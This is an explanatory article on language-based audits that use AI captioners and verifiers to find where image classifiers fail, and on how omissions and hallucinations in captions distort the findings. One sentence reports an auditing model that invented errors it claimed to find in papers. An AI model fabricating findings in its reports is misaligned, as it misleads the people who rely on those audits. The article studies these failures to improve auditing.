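# Blind Spots and Hallucinations of the Auditing Model in Automated Failure Discovery

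## How a language-based audit finds failures, and the ways it can go wrong

Automated failure discovery uses AI models to find the kinds of input on which another AI model makes mistakes, and to describe those inputs in words. The model being examined is the audited model, and the model or set of models that searches for its mistakes is the auditor. An audit of an image classifier might produce a sentence such as "the classifier often misses waterbirds in front of trees". Engineers can then collect more photographs of waterbirds in forests, retrain the classifier, or avoid using it in forests. But the auditor also consists of trained models, which make their own mistakes, and an engineer who reads only the final sentence cannot see those mistakes.

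### A classifier that relies on the background

The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset built to study this kind of mistake. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

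The background therefore predicts the label very well in the training data, although it is not part of what "waterbird" means. Such a feature is called spurious. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on these pictures in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average is high partly because it weights each combination by its share of the training set, where combinations that break the usual link between bird and background are rare. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since the classifier got every training image right.

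A group of inputs that share a feature, and on which the audited model errs much more often than elsewhere, is a failure slice. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, give a formal version. Let $S_{y,\text{attr}}$ be the images of class $y$ that have some attribute, $S_{y,\neg\text{attr}}$ the images of the same class that lack it, and $e(\cdot)$ the model's error rate on a set of images. The attribute is an error attribute if

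$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}}).$$

The comparison stays within one class because some classes are harder than others, and any feature common in a hard class would otherwise appear to cause failures. The sign $\gg$ has no fixed threshold, but Liu and colleagues required an accuracy gap of at least 10% in their experiments. The definition does not require a feature to cause the failures, so a harmless feature that usually accompanies the damaging one can also satisfy it.

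A failure hypothesis is a sentence stating that the audited model errs more when a named feature is present, or when it is absent. In Waterbirds, every image has a label for its background, so anyone can test the hypothesis about trees by counting errors. Most datasets label only the class, so they don't record which photographs contain trees, fog or a human hand. Language-based audits use AI models to supply that information.

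### Bias-to-Text, step by step

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, by Kim, Mo and colleagues, introduces Bias-to-Text (B2T), a method that starts with a classifier and a set of validation images with correct class labels. For one class at a time, such as waterbirds, B2T collects the images that the classifier got wrong.

A vision-language model called a captioner then writes a description of each of these images. B2T uses ClipCap by default. For a waterbird pasted onto a forest, it might write "a bird in the forest". A keyword-extraction algorithm then picks out words that are common across the captions. These include "forest" but also "bird", which is common in the captions of the misclassified images only because it is common in the captions of all the images.

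To separate the two, B2T scores each keyword with CLIP, a contrastive image-text embedding. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both output vectors of the same length. Training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so that afterwards the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a text fits an image. For a keyword $a$ and a set of images $D$, B2T averages this fit:

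$$\text{sim}(a,D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} f_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot f_{\text{text}}(a),$$

where $f_{\text{image}}$ and $f_{\text{text}}$ give the vectors, scaled to length one. The keyword's score is its average fit to the misclassified images minus its average fit to the correctly classified ones:

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(a) = \text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}}).$$

For the waterbird class, Kim and colleagues obtained scores of 2.85 for "bamboo", 2.27 for "forest" and 2.24 for "woods", while the generic words "bird" and "species" scored slightly below zero, at −0.17 and −0.09. (The score is a difference between two cosines, which cannot exceed 2, so the published scores must be on a larger scale, probably multiplied by 100.) The three high-scoring words describe land backgrounds, where the classifier fails on waterbirds because it relies on water as a shortcut.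 For landbirds, the method returns "ocean".

As evidence that a high score means a real failure, Kim and colleagues computed a second number for each keyword, which they call subgroup accuracy. It is in effect the chance that a correctly classified waterbird fits the keyword better than a misclassified one, with 0.5 meaning no difference. The three land words have values between 0.25 and 0.29, and the two generic words are at 0.5 or just above. Across keywords, subgroup accuracy correlates with the score at −0.95. This is weaker support than it looks, because both numbers come from the same CLIP similarities and the same split into right and wrong images, so they were almost bound to correlate. A better test used the keywords to guess the background of each image and compared the guesses with the true labels. B2T came close to the best possible result and beat three earlier methods. El Kayouhi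 et al., in *Revisiting B2T*, repeated the work and confirmed that B2T can extract keywords from captions, identify which of them represent a bias, and outperform other discovery methods.

Still, Waterbirds is about the easiest possible case, because the spurious feature fills most of the picture and has an everyday name, and the researchers knew about it before they began.

### The five parts of an audit

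Like B2T, other language-based audits describe the inputs, embed them, propose failure hypotheses, verify those hypotheses, and report the ones that remain. They use different models and sometimes do these steps in a different order.

A captioner usually writes the descriptions, but Liu and colleagues, who audited chest X-ray classifiers, took theirs from radiologists' reports and the technical data stored with each scan.

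B2T uses the embedding late in the process, to take measurements, whereas the X-ray audit starts with it. The X-ray audit builds on an earlier method, Domino, which looks for clusters of high error among the embedded images and only then searches for words to describe them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls this order "slice-then-tag" and contrasts it with "tag-then-slice", in which the auditor first tags every image and then looks for tags, or combinations of tags, with high error rates. Clustering first can produce groups that share no feature a person would recognise, along with incoherent descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana", an example from *HiBug2*. Tagging first gives readable groups, but the auditor can find only failures that its tags express, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as tags are added.

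The proposer is the component that suggests failure hypotheses. In B2T it is little more than a word count. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff, in which a language model reads captions from two sets of images and lists candidate differences between the sets. Because no current model can reliably reason over thousands of images at once, the proposer works from a sample. *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts VisDiff to radiology, draws 20 images at random from each set. If a feature occurs in 5% of the misclassified images, a draw misses it about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), and the proposer can then only guess at it.

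The verifier tests each proposal, normally on the full sets. The VisDiff paper tried three kinds of verifier: a vision-language model that checked each image for the proposed feature, a language model that read only the caption, and a CLIP-type similarity like the one in B2T. A verifier that reads only captions misses whatever the captioner left out, whereas one that looks at the image has a chance to contradict the caption.

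A real failure can pass through the other four parts of an audit and still be left out at the reporting stage, because reporting involves thresholds. HiBug2 discards any combination of tags with fewer than ten images. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature only when the statistical interval around its effect excludes zero, and its charts by default leave out shifts smaller than five percentage points.

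### Four ways an audit fails

An audit can miss a failure by not reporting a real failure slice. It can also report a false hypothesis, one that is untrue or names the wrong feature. Four kinds of mistake lead to these missed failures and false hypotheses.

**A feature is never described.** The captioner causes this failure. If it writes "a large white bird" and leaves out the forest, no later step that works from captions can recover the forest. Omissions, which are features visible in the image but missing from the caption, can arise in more than one way. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) separates objects that a model did not detect from objects that it left out of its description but could name when asked. A more specific question might recover the second kind. In audits that tag images first, the list of attributes can have the same effect as a poor caption.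 Chen and colleagues found that existing methods concentrate on the main object and its colour or type, and often overlook the background. An audit that used such a list would never find the failure in Waterbirds.

Omission is usually partial, and Parent and colleagues worked out what partial omission does. Their system, SPELUNKA, audits image-retrieval models by comparing how often captions mention a feature in the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. Suppose the captioner mentions a feature in a fraction $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and in a fraction $\beta$ of those that do not. Then

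$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in the feature's frequency between the two sets. The same algebra applies to misclassified and correctly classified images. Say that forest appears in 70% of the wrong images and 30% of the right ones, a true difference of 40 points. A captioner with $\alpha=0.30$ and $\beta=0.02$ shrinks it to about 11 points. With $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.01$ it falls to 3.6, below a five-point threshold, and the audit stays silent about a very large effect.

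Parent and colleagues conclude that a biased captioner does not corrupt the direction of a finding so long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This holds if each rate is the same for misclassified and correctly classified images, but the rates can differ. Suppose dim light confuses both the classifier and the captioner. Forest might be present in 60% of the misclassified images and 50% of the correctly classified ones, while the captioner mentions it in half of the forest images in the first set and four fifths of those in the second. Forest would then appear in the captions of 30% of the misclassified images and 40% of the others, which reverses the direction of the finding. In SPELUNKA's own trial on Waterbirds, "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" were frequent in the captions. This is evidence that the captioner mentions backgrounds, but it does not test the rest of the audit.

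**A feature is invented.** The captioner is again the usual cause. It hallucinates when it mentions an object or attribute that the image does not contain. Hallucinations that occur equally often in both sets cancel out in the subtraction. The dangerous ones correlate with something visible in the image, and *Symbal* (2026) describes a method for detecting such systematic errors in captions. B2T's results include a likely example. On photographs with an artificial frost effect, the captioner produced phrases like "a bird on a frozen window", and B2T returned the keyword "window". Kim and colleagues explain, plausibly, that the frosted pictures resemble scenes behind a window, but an engineer who took the keyword literally would photograph birds through glass. Language models later in the pipeline can also invent things. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) found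 that a model searching large batches of papers for planted errors recovered 2.8% of them and made up others.

**The wrong feature is named.** This mistake comes mainly from the proposer, though an embedding that is poor at binding (representing which attribute belongs to which object) can also cause it. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues corrupted the training labels of frontal chest X-rays, so that frontal view was the true error attribute. Their audit kept returning the word "portable". Portable machines take frontal images, so a radiologist could work out the connection, but a hospital manager might order an inspection of the portable machines. Exposing the mistake requires comparing frontal images from portable machines with frontal images from fixed ones. Counting errors would not be enough, because X-rays from portable machines really would have a higher error rate.

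**A wrong claim passes the check.** The verifier causes this, most obviously when it resembles the component it checks. *RECAP* (2026), a study of models that check their own answers about spatial relations, found cases where the answer and the follow-up check supported the same wrong relation. B2T risks a similar error because ClipCap writes its captions from CLIP's image vectors and CLIP then scores the keywords. Kim and colleagues tried other captioners and scoring models and found the keywords reasonably stable, which is some reassurance for the datasets they used. A verifier can also reject a true hypothesis.

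### Who decides what counts as an error

B2T needs correct labels to separate the images a model classified correctly from those it got wrong, but labels contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggested that B2T could also find these mistakes, such as bees labelled as flies. This is the only one of their claims that El Kayouhi et al. rejected outright.

Even perfect labels show only which individual answers are wrong, not which failure slices an audit should have found, so they can't be used to determine what it missed. Researchers get around this by planting flaws for the audit to find. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a language model that could only query the audited models found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. However, the prompt had named the kinds of problem to look for, so this result is little evidence of how well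 the model finds flaws it hasn't been told to look for. The same language model also listed unexpected relationships in the audited models' predictions, but only about one in nine of those held in later patients. Checking the relationships against the training data raised that share to a third.

Some audits use no labels. SPELUNKA reports that a retrieval model returns too many smiling faces for "good person", and leaves it to people to judge whether this is a fault. AuditDM, presented in *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), uses other models to define errors. It trains a vision-language model to write questions and alter images so that the audited model's answer differs from the one a group of reference models agrees on. The method assumes that a question is answerable if the reference models agree on it, and that the audited model is rarely right when all of them are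 wrong. A manual check of 1,000 of the resulting disagreements found that the audited model had failed in 81.3% of them. In 11.5% the question was ambiguous and the audited model's answer was acceptable, and in 7.2% the question could not be answered from the image.

So almost one in five of these reported failures was not a failure of the audited model. The hand check measured this false alarm rate, which is tolerable for many purposes, but it could not measure how many failures the audit missed. When the reference models give the same wrong answer as the audited model, there is no disagreement, so people never inspect the case.

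## What captions leave out

Most captioners combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, with a language model, which turns those vectors into text. Either part can leave out fog in a photograph. The encoder may produce nearly the same vectors for a foggy road as for a clear one, so changing the prompt won't bring the fog into the caption. Or the vectors may encode the fog while the language model writes only about the cars.

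### Registered by the encoder, missing from the text

To find out where a model loses a feature, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the encoder's vectors while the encoder stays unchanged. If the probe succeeds where the whole model fails, the encoder's vectors do contain the feature, and the model lost it at a later stage.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with direct readouts of their own encoders on six visual tasks, such as estimating depth and matching a marked point in one picture to the corresponding point in another. The full models did much worse than their encoders, often close to chance.

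Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. Probes at every layer of the language model were about as accurate as the encoder, which suggests that the visual information does not degrade much there. Adding trainable vectors in front of the prompt helped only a little, which suggests that bad wording was not the main problem. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the language model and the projector that connects them, one at a time, and tuning the language model helped most. They concluded that the language model fails to use visual information that is easily accessible to it, and relies instead on what is likely from the text alone.

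*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found losses in both the image encoder and the language model. On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, a probe on InstructBLIP's encoder scored 98.0 and a probe on its response representations scored 95.0, but its written answers scored 70.0. The study attributed most of the difficulty with fine-grained categories and counting to the language model, but found that the encoders themselves captured little about spatial arrangement. If a classifier fails when objects are arranged unusually, a captioner built on such an encoder may lack the information to describe the arrangement.

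*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply, so not everything stays as accessible as in the tasks of Fu and colleagues. The language model can also make up for weaker visual vectors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reduced the context available in these vectors in three models with CLIP encoders, and the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

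Probe results can mislead in both directions. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that a poor result does not prove the information is absent, since a different probe might find it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that a good result can overstate how far a model relies on the image, unless researchers also repeat the test without the image. Probing is also an easier task than captioning, because a probe is trained on labels for a particular feature, while a captioner has to select what to mention from everything in the picture.

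Probing requires access to a model's internal vectors, so most of this work concerns fairly small open models. Outsiders can see only the strongest models' answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

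The 73% is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate. It depends on how many prompts involve images, and Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Still, these models were answering a specific question about the picture, whereas an audit that asks only for a description gives the model no hint that the steam matters.

### How much of an image a caption covers

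In *CapProbe*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured omission directly. They divided 346 images into regions, including backgrounds such as sky and walls, and used AI models to write multiple-choice questions about each region. After human annotators checked the questions, 25,650 remained, or about 74 per image. Thirteen vision-language models described every image in detail. A separate language model, which saw only the description, then answered each question or chose an option meaning "not mentioned".

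Coverage is the share of questions that this reader answered. It ranged from 36.4% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 73.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 58.3%. The reader's answers were right 93% to 94% of the time for every captioner, so the captioners differed mainly in how much they left out. Even with the best descriptions, the reader left more than a quarter of the questions unanswered.

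These percentages depend on the reader, which can decline to answer or correctly guess a detail that the caption omits. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped to write the questions, which may have favoured its own descriptions. Many of the questions concern details that no audit would need. The differences between kinds of question are more useful here. All the models did worst on counts, camera features (such as viewpoint and framing) and attributes (such as colour, shape and texture), and relatively well on recognising objects and the general scene. The forest behind a waterbird is part of the general scene, so success on Waterbirds is poor evidence that an audit would notice a classifier failing on images taken from low angles.

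What a caption leaves out also depends on which model writes it. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four models describe the same 10,000 images and trained a text classifier to identify which model had written each caption. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote about lighting, Gemini 1.5 Pro about camera angle, GPT-4o about the main objects and their layout, and Qwen3-VL about contrast and depth of field.

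A classifier could tell captioners apart by learning stock phrases, such as GPT-4o's "image depicts". Tao and colleagues therefore had another model paraphrase the captions, and a classifier still identified which of three captioners had written them in about 96% to 98% of cases. It was right in 93% of cases when given only keywords from each caption. So the captioners do differ in what they mention. If an audited model fails on photographs taken from below, an audit that uses Gemini's captions has a fair chance of finding the failure, while one that uses GPT-4o's may miss it. B2T's keywords stayed reasonably stable across captioners, but that is probably because almost any captioner mentions a background that fills the picture.

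### What omission does to a real failure

SPELUNKA's formula describes how omission shrinks a difference in how often a feature occurs. Many audits instead compare the error rate on images whose captions mention the feature with the error rate on the rest, and this gap shrinks by a different amount. Suppose a feature $F$ occurs in a share $p$ of the images, and the audited model's error rate is $e_1$ on images with the feature and $e_0$ on images without it. The captioner mentions the feature with probability $r$ when it is present and $h$ when it is absent ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ in SPELUNKA's formula).

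Assume that mentions are independent of the audited model's errors once it is known whether the feature is present. The images whose captions mention the feature, $M$, are then a mixture of images that really have it and images that do not, so their error rate is

$$P(\text{error}\mid M) = e_0 + (e_1-e_0)\,P(F\mid M).$$

The same equation holds for captions without a mention, with $\neg M$ in place of $M$. Subtracting one from the other gives

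$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (e_1-e_0)\,\big[P(F\mid M)-P(F\mid \neg M)\big],$$

and Bayes' rule supplies the two probabilities:

$$P(F\mid M)=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)h},\qquad P(F\mid \neg M)=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-h)}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain the feature, and the audited model errs on 40% of those and 10% of the others. With $r=0.3$ and $h=0.02$, the captioner mentions the feature in 30 of the 100 images that have it and in 18 of the 900 that do not. Of the 48 images whose captions mention the feature, 62.5% contain it, compared with 70 of the other 952, or 7.4%. The difference is about 55 percentage points, so grouping images by caption gives an error-rate gap of about 16.5 points instead of the true 30.

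An engineer would still notice a gap of 16.5 points, but it is now based on 48 images. The last column of the table shows each gap divided by its standard error, which is how much the gap typically varies by chance.

| $r$ | $h$ | Captions that mention the feature | Observed gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 27.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 48 | 16.5 | 2.5 |
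| 0.05 | 0.02 | 23 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

With perfect captions, the gap is six standard errors wide. At 2.5 standard errors it would still pass an ordinary significance test, but if an audit tests a hundred harmless keywords, about one of them would show a gap that large by chance. An auditor who corrects for the number of tests would discard the real failure along with the false ones. When $r$ equals $h$, a mention carries no information about the image, and the gap vanishes however badly the audited model fails.

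In the row with $h=0$, omission alone hardly shrinks the gap for a rare feature, because the 70 overlooked images are mixed in with 900 others. Omission mostly reduces the number of images the audit can use, while false mentions cause most of the shrinkage. But if the feature were common, appearing in half the images, omission alone (still with $r=0.3$ and $h=0$) would cut the gap from 30 points to 17.6, because many of the images without a mention would also contain the feature.

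If mentions are not independent of the audited model's errors, the gap can also change sign, as in the earlier example of dim light.

### Why absences go unmentioned

Some failures occur because something is missing from the picture. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse, and doctors often treat it by draining the air through a chest tube. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, and a classifier can learn to rely on it. The classifier then misses pneumothorax more often in patients without a tube, including those not yet treated. An auditor could find this pattern in the captions of the misclassified images only if they mentioned the lack of a tube.

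People rarely write such captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain this with the linguist Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers give as much information as the situation calls for and no more. Someone captioning a photograph of a dog and a cat has no reason to mention that it contains no parrots. They searched for keywords and checked samples by hand, and estimated that only about 0.1% of captions contain a real negation about the image, both in LAION, a huge collection of web images with their text, and in COCO, whose captions come from paid annotators. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

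Models trained on such text learn the same pattern. The estimate was still only 1.4% in the training data of the model LLaVA-1.5, much of which GPT-4 wrote. So $r$ is probably close to zero for the phrase "no chest tube", and by the calculation above, there is almost nothing left to find.

The presence of a tube is easier to detect than its absence. If captions mention tubes when they are there, "tube" will be common in the captions of correctly classified images and rare in the others. B2T would give the word a strongly negative score, but it takes its candidate keywords from the misclassified images, so "tube" may never become a candidate. Taking keywords from both sets would be an easy fix. The auditor would also have to restate the result "succeeds with a tube" as "fails without one".

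*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes another method that might identify the tube. It adjusts a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate one class of the audited model. It then captions those pictures, and a vision-language model summarises what the classifier seems to respond to. For a pneumothorax detector that relies on tubes, the pictures should show tubes, which the captioner could then mention. However, Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on birds, faces and everyday objects, and a general-purpose image generator may not draw convincing X-rays.

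Even an auditor that proposes "no chest tube" needs a verifier that handles negation correctly. Kamath and colleagues gave CLIP-type models an image and four captions, each stating that an object did *not* have some attribute. Only one caption was true. Five models of different sizes picked it 11.5% to 13.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They tended to ignore the "not" and pick a caption that named a visible attribute. It is safer to have the verifier check for a tube and then count the images where it finds none.

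### Longer captions, direct questions and closer views

Longer captions reduce omissions, but unevenly. In the *CapProbe* test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage and wrote the longest captions, averaging 561 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 173 for GPT-4o. But two Qwen models that both averaged 409 tokens had coverage of 59% and 66%, and another that averaged 553 tokens had just under 66%.

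Longer captions also do little to supply the kinds of information that people don't think to give. Kamath and colleagues found that forcing annotators to write more produced more of what they already tended to mention. Asking for the missing information worked much better. For the same set of images, 2 of 100 captions contained a real negation under COCO's original instructions, and 52 did when the instructions explicitly requested negations. The study used human annotators, and a captioning model might respond less well, but such instructions take almost no effort to try.

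A longer caption also contains more claims that could be false. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that a wordy model covers more of a list of target objects just because its captions contain more claims. Training against false claims can lead a model to hallucinate less only by writing more cautious captions, so *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts missing facts separately from hallucinations. An auditor choosing a captioner needs both figures, because a gain in $r$ may come with a rise in $h$.

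Direct questions, such as "Is there a chest tube in this image?", can recover details that the image encoder captured but the caption left out. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill a blank in a sentence about a picture. In one example, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and a model relying on the text's usual associations fills in "volleyball" for the women. Four models sometimes kept such wrong answers despite seeing the image, but when asked directly whether the correct thing was present, they said yes in 64% to 93% of those cases. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, also cite a finding that models that invent objects in long captions correctly deny those objects when asked about them.

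But the models studied by Fang and colleagues also said yes too often. When asked about false alternatives, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, they were right in only 16% to 30% of the same cases. The models had already gone wrong in these cases, so the figures overstate the problem for ordinary images. Still, a tendency to say yes raises $h$. Suppose that a direct question raises $r$ from 0.3 to 0.9 in the example above, but also raises $h$ from 0.02 to 0.2. The observed gap then falls from 16.5 points to 9.6, just under the ten-point minimum that the X-ray audit used. The evidence for the gap is stronger, at about 3.6 standard errors, because the verifier now marks 270 images instead of 48. An audit with a fixed ten-point threshold would still drop the failure, but one that used a significance test would be more likely to keep it.

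The larger difficulty is that someone has to think of the question, so direct questions work better for verifying a failure hypothesis than for discovering one.

A caption for a busy street may never mention the one face that a detector missed behind a road sign. Region-level captions are meant to make such small details harder to overlook. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the vision-language model the location of each object or error and has it describe that region. The paper tests this approach on a single hypothesis, "faces partially hidden by objects". Of the ten cases that best matched the hypothesis, 80% belonged to the failure slice that human experts had marked, compared with 60% when the audit used whole images. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one hypothesis, and partly hidden faces are a failure that a closer look should help to find. A crop can also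 hide the cause of an error when that cause lies elsewhere in the image.

When nobody knows which region matters, the model's own attention may help find it. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in the deeper layers to find the regions that held the evidence for an answer, and highlighted them by masking. This improved accuracy in several model families without further training. But like a direct question, this method requires the auditor to already have something specific to look for.

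Zhang and colleagues also tested region captions as a source of new hypotheses. On a benchmark of object detection failures, hypotheses drawn from the captions alone had a precision of 0.21 in the ten best matches, compared with 0.62 for those a language model proposed from general knowledge. Combining the two sources gave 0.73, and only 14% of the patterns overlapped. The captions therefore added some failures that the language model had not proposed, even though the system had specified which attributes the captioner should describe.

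## When the captioner invents an attribute

ShareGPT4V is a large collection of images with model-written captions, which developers use to train vision-language models. Some of its captions mention a white tablecloth that is not in the picture. If a classifier does badly on pictures of tables, an audit that relies on such captions may report that the classifier fails on white tablecloths. The statistics could be sound even though the pictures don't contain a white tablecloth.

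The annotation guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) count text as a hallucination if it is inaccurate or more specific than the image justifies. For example, "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows an ordinary tropical beach. That guess could cause an audit to report a failure on beaches as a failure on Thailand. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes invented objects, wrong attributes of real objects (such as colour, number or action) and wrong relations between objects. Any of these errors can become the named feature in a failure hypothesis.

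### How researchers measure hallucination

CHAIR, a metric from 2018, compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of the objects known to be in the image. It measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and researchers usually also report the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. The second number can be much larger. Han and colleagues report that on AMBER, a later benchmark that uses the metric, 7.8% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were absent, but 36.4% of its captions contained a hallucination.

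CHAIR checks only the objects on its list. Researchers usually run it on the COCO dataset, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. These include handbags and dining tables but not tablecloths, so an invented tablecloth would not affect the score.

POPE (2023) instead asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a handbag in the image?" and scores the answers as classifications. The version described in *Beyond Logits* (2026) has over 20,000 questions. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the COCO labels behind the benchmark and found enough mistakes to change the ranking of models substantially. Even with corrected labels, many models were right more than 90% of the time both when the object was present and when it was absent, so POPE no longer separates them well.

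POPE also measures how a model answers questions, which can differ from what it mentions unprompted. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model answered yes for 7% of 108 photographs when asked about an object that was absent, but none of its one-sentence captions mentioned that object. So an auditor can't use a POPE score as an estimate of $h$, the rate of false mentions in captions.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly by having people check captions sentence by sentence. They found errors in 6.5% of sentences from GPT-5, released in August 2025, and in 26.6% of sentences from the ShareGPT4V project's captioner, released in 2023. Given the length of their captions, this is an average of about one false sentence in every three or four captions from GPT-5, and more than two per caption from the older model. For many of the captioners, wrong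 attributes were the most common kind of error.

The first sentence of a caption, which tends to describe the whole scene, was less likely to be wrong than the next few. An audit could keep only that sentence, but it would lose most of the detail in a long caption. Some proposers put several images into one prompt, which is riskier. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 64.4%.

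### Errors triggered by something in the picture

Random hallucinations mostly cancel out. If a captioner adds "tablecloth" to 1% of its captions at random, the audited model's error rate on those images will differ from its error rate on the rest only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the dataset grows.

Something that really is in the image triggers systematic hallucination. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looked for such triggers. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 listed things that often appear near it, such as a road. An object detector then ranked images *without* a hydrant by how clearly they showed a road. The researchers then asked a vision-language model whether the images at the top and bottom of the ranking contained a hydrant.

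On COCO images, Qwen3.5 wrongly answered yes 6.8% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.3% when it was not. The rates were 11.2% and 1.4% for GPT-4o-mini, and 21.8% and 2.7% for LLaVA-1.6. These are averages over many objects, but for each object Hosseini and colleagues used the trigger with the largest effect out of up to 32 candidates, so a typical pairing of object and trigger would cause fewer errors.

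Language habits explain part of the effect. Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a randomly chosen image and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to the sentence. False sentences got a higher probability than true ones, which suggests that captioners' mistakes tend to be things people often write.

But some errors seem to begin before the model writes anything. In a single example from *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA reported a nonexistent bench in a photograph of a skateboarder, and a probe detected strong signs of a bench in the model's internal representation of parts of the image. Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, with no language model involved, and these classifiers also recognised objects less well outside their usual surroundings.

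### How Symbal finds these patterns

In July 2026, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues presented *Symbal*, a method for finding systematic hallucinations in a large set of captions. It pairs a false statement that recurs in the captions with the visible feature that accompanies it. In radiology, it might pair false reports of an enlarged heart with pacemakers.

Symbal's first stage looks for the false statement. It splits every caption into sentences and groups sentences with similar meanings. Another AI model, the scorer, scores each sentence on whether it fits its image. Symbal then takes the group with the worst average score, and a language model describes what its sentences have in common.

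The second stage looks for the trigger. It collects the images whose captions contain a sentence from that group, clusters them by appearance and picks the cluster where the statement fits worst. A model then names what those images share.

The grouping matters because the scorer makes mistakes on individual sentences, and averaging over a group reduces their effect. When Varma and colleagues removed the grouping, the method's first guess at the false statement was right in 41.9% of the photograph datasets instead of 92.8%. For the trigger, accuracy fell from 49.7% to 3.6%.

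Nobody has a complete list of the systematic errors in real captions, so the researchers added errors themselves. Their benchmark, SymbalBench, has 420 datasets, 360 of photographs and 60 of chest X-rays. In each dataset, they inserted a false statement into human-written captions or reports, more often when the image showed a chosen feature. A method succeeded if its top five guesses for the false statement included the right one and its top five guesses for the feature did too.

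Symbal succeeded on 63.8% of the datasets. The best baseline, a language model that received a sample of the dataset as text and had to find the pattern in one step, managed 17.1% at most. The results differ a good deal between the two kinds of image:

| Success within five guesses | Photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Symbal, without reference captions | 69.7% | 28.3% |
| Best baseline, without reference captions | 13.9% | 21.7% |
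| Symbal, with reference captions | 51.9% | 48.3% |
| Best baseline, with reference captions | 17.2% | 11.7% |

A reference caption is a second, correct description written by a person. Without one, Symbal solved 17 of the 60 X-ray datasets, barely more than the baseline's 13. Using radiologists' reports as reference captions helped considerably. On photographs, human captions made the results worse, probably because they are so short that they often leave out true details.

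Even the figure for photographs may be optimistic. Some of the planted errors are absurd, such as a giraffe in pictures of ovens, and a scorer should catch those more easily than a plausible one, such as a tablecloth. Symbal also does worse when it gets one guess instead of five. Its first guess was right for 49.2% of the photograph datasets and 6.7% of the X-ray datasets.

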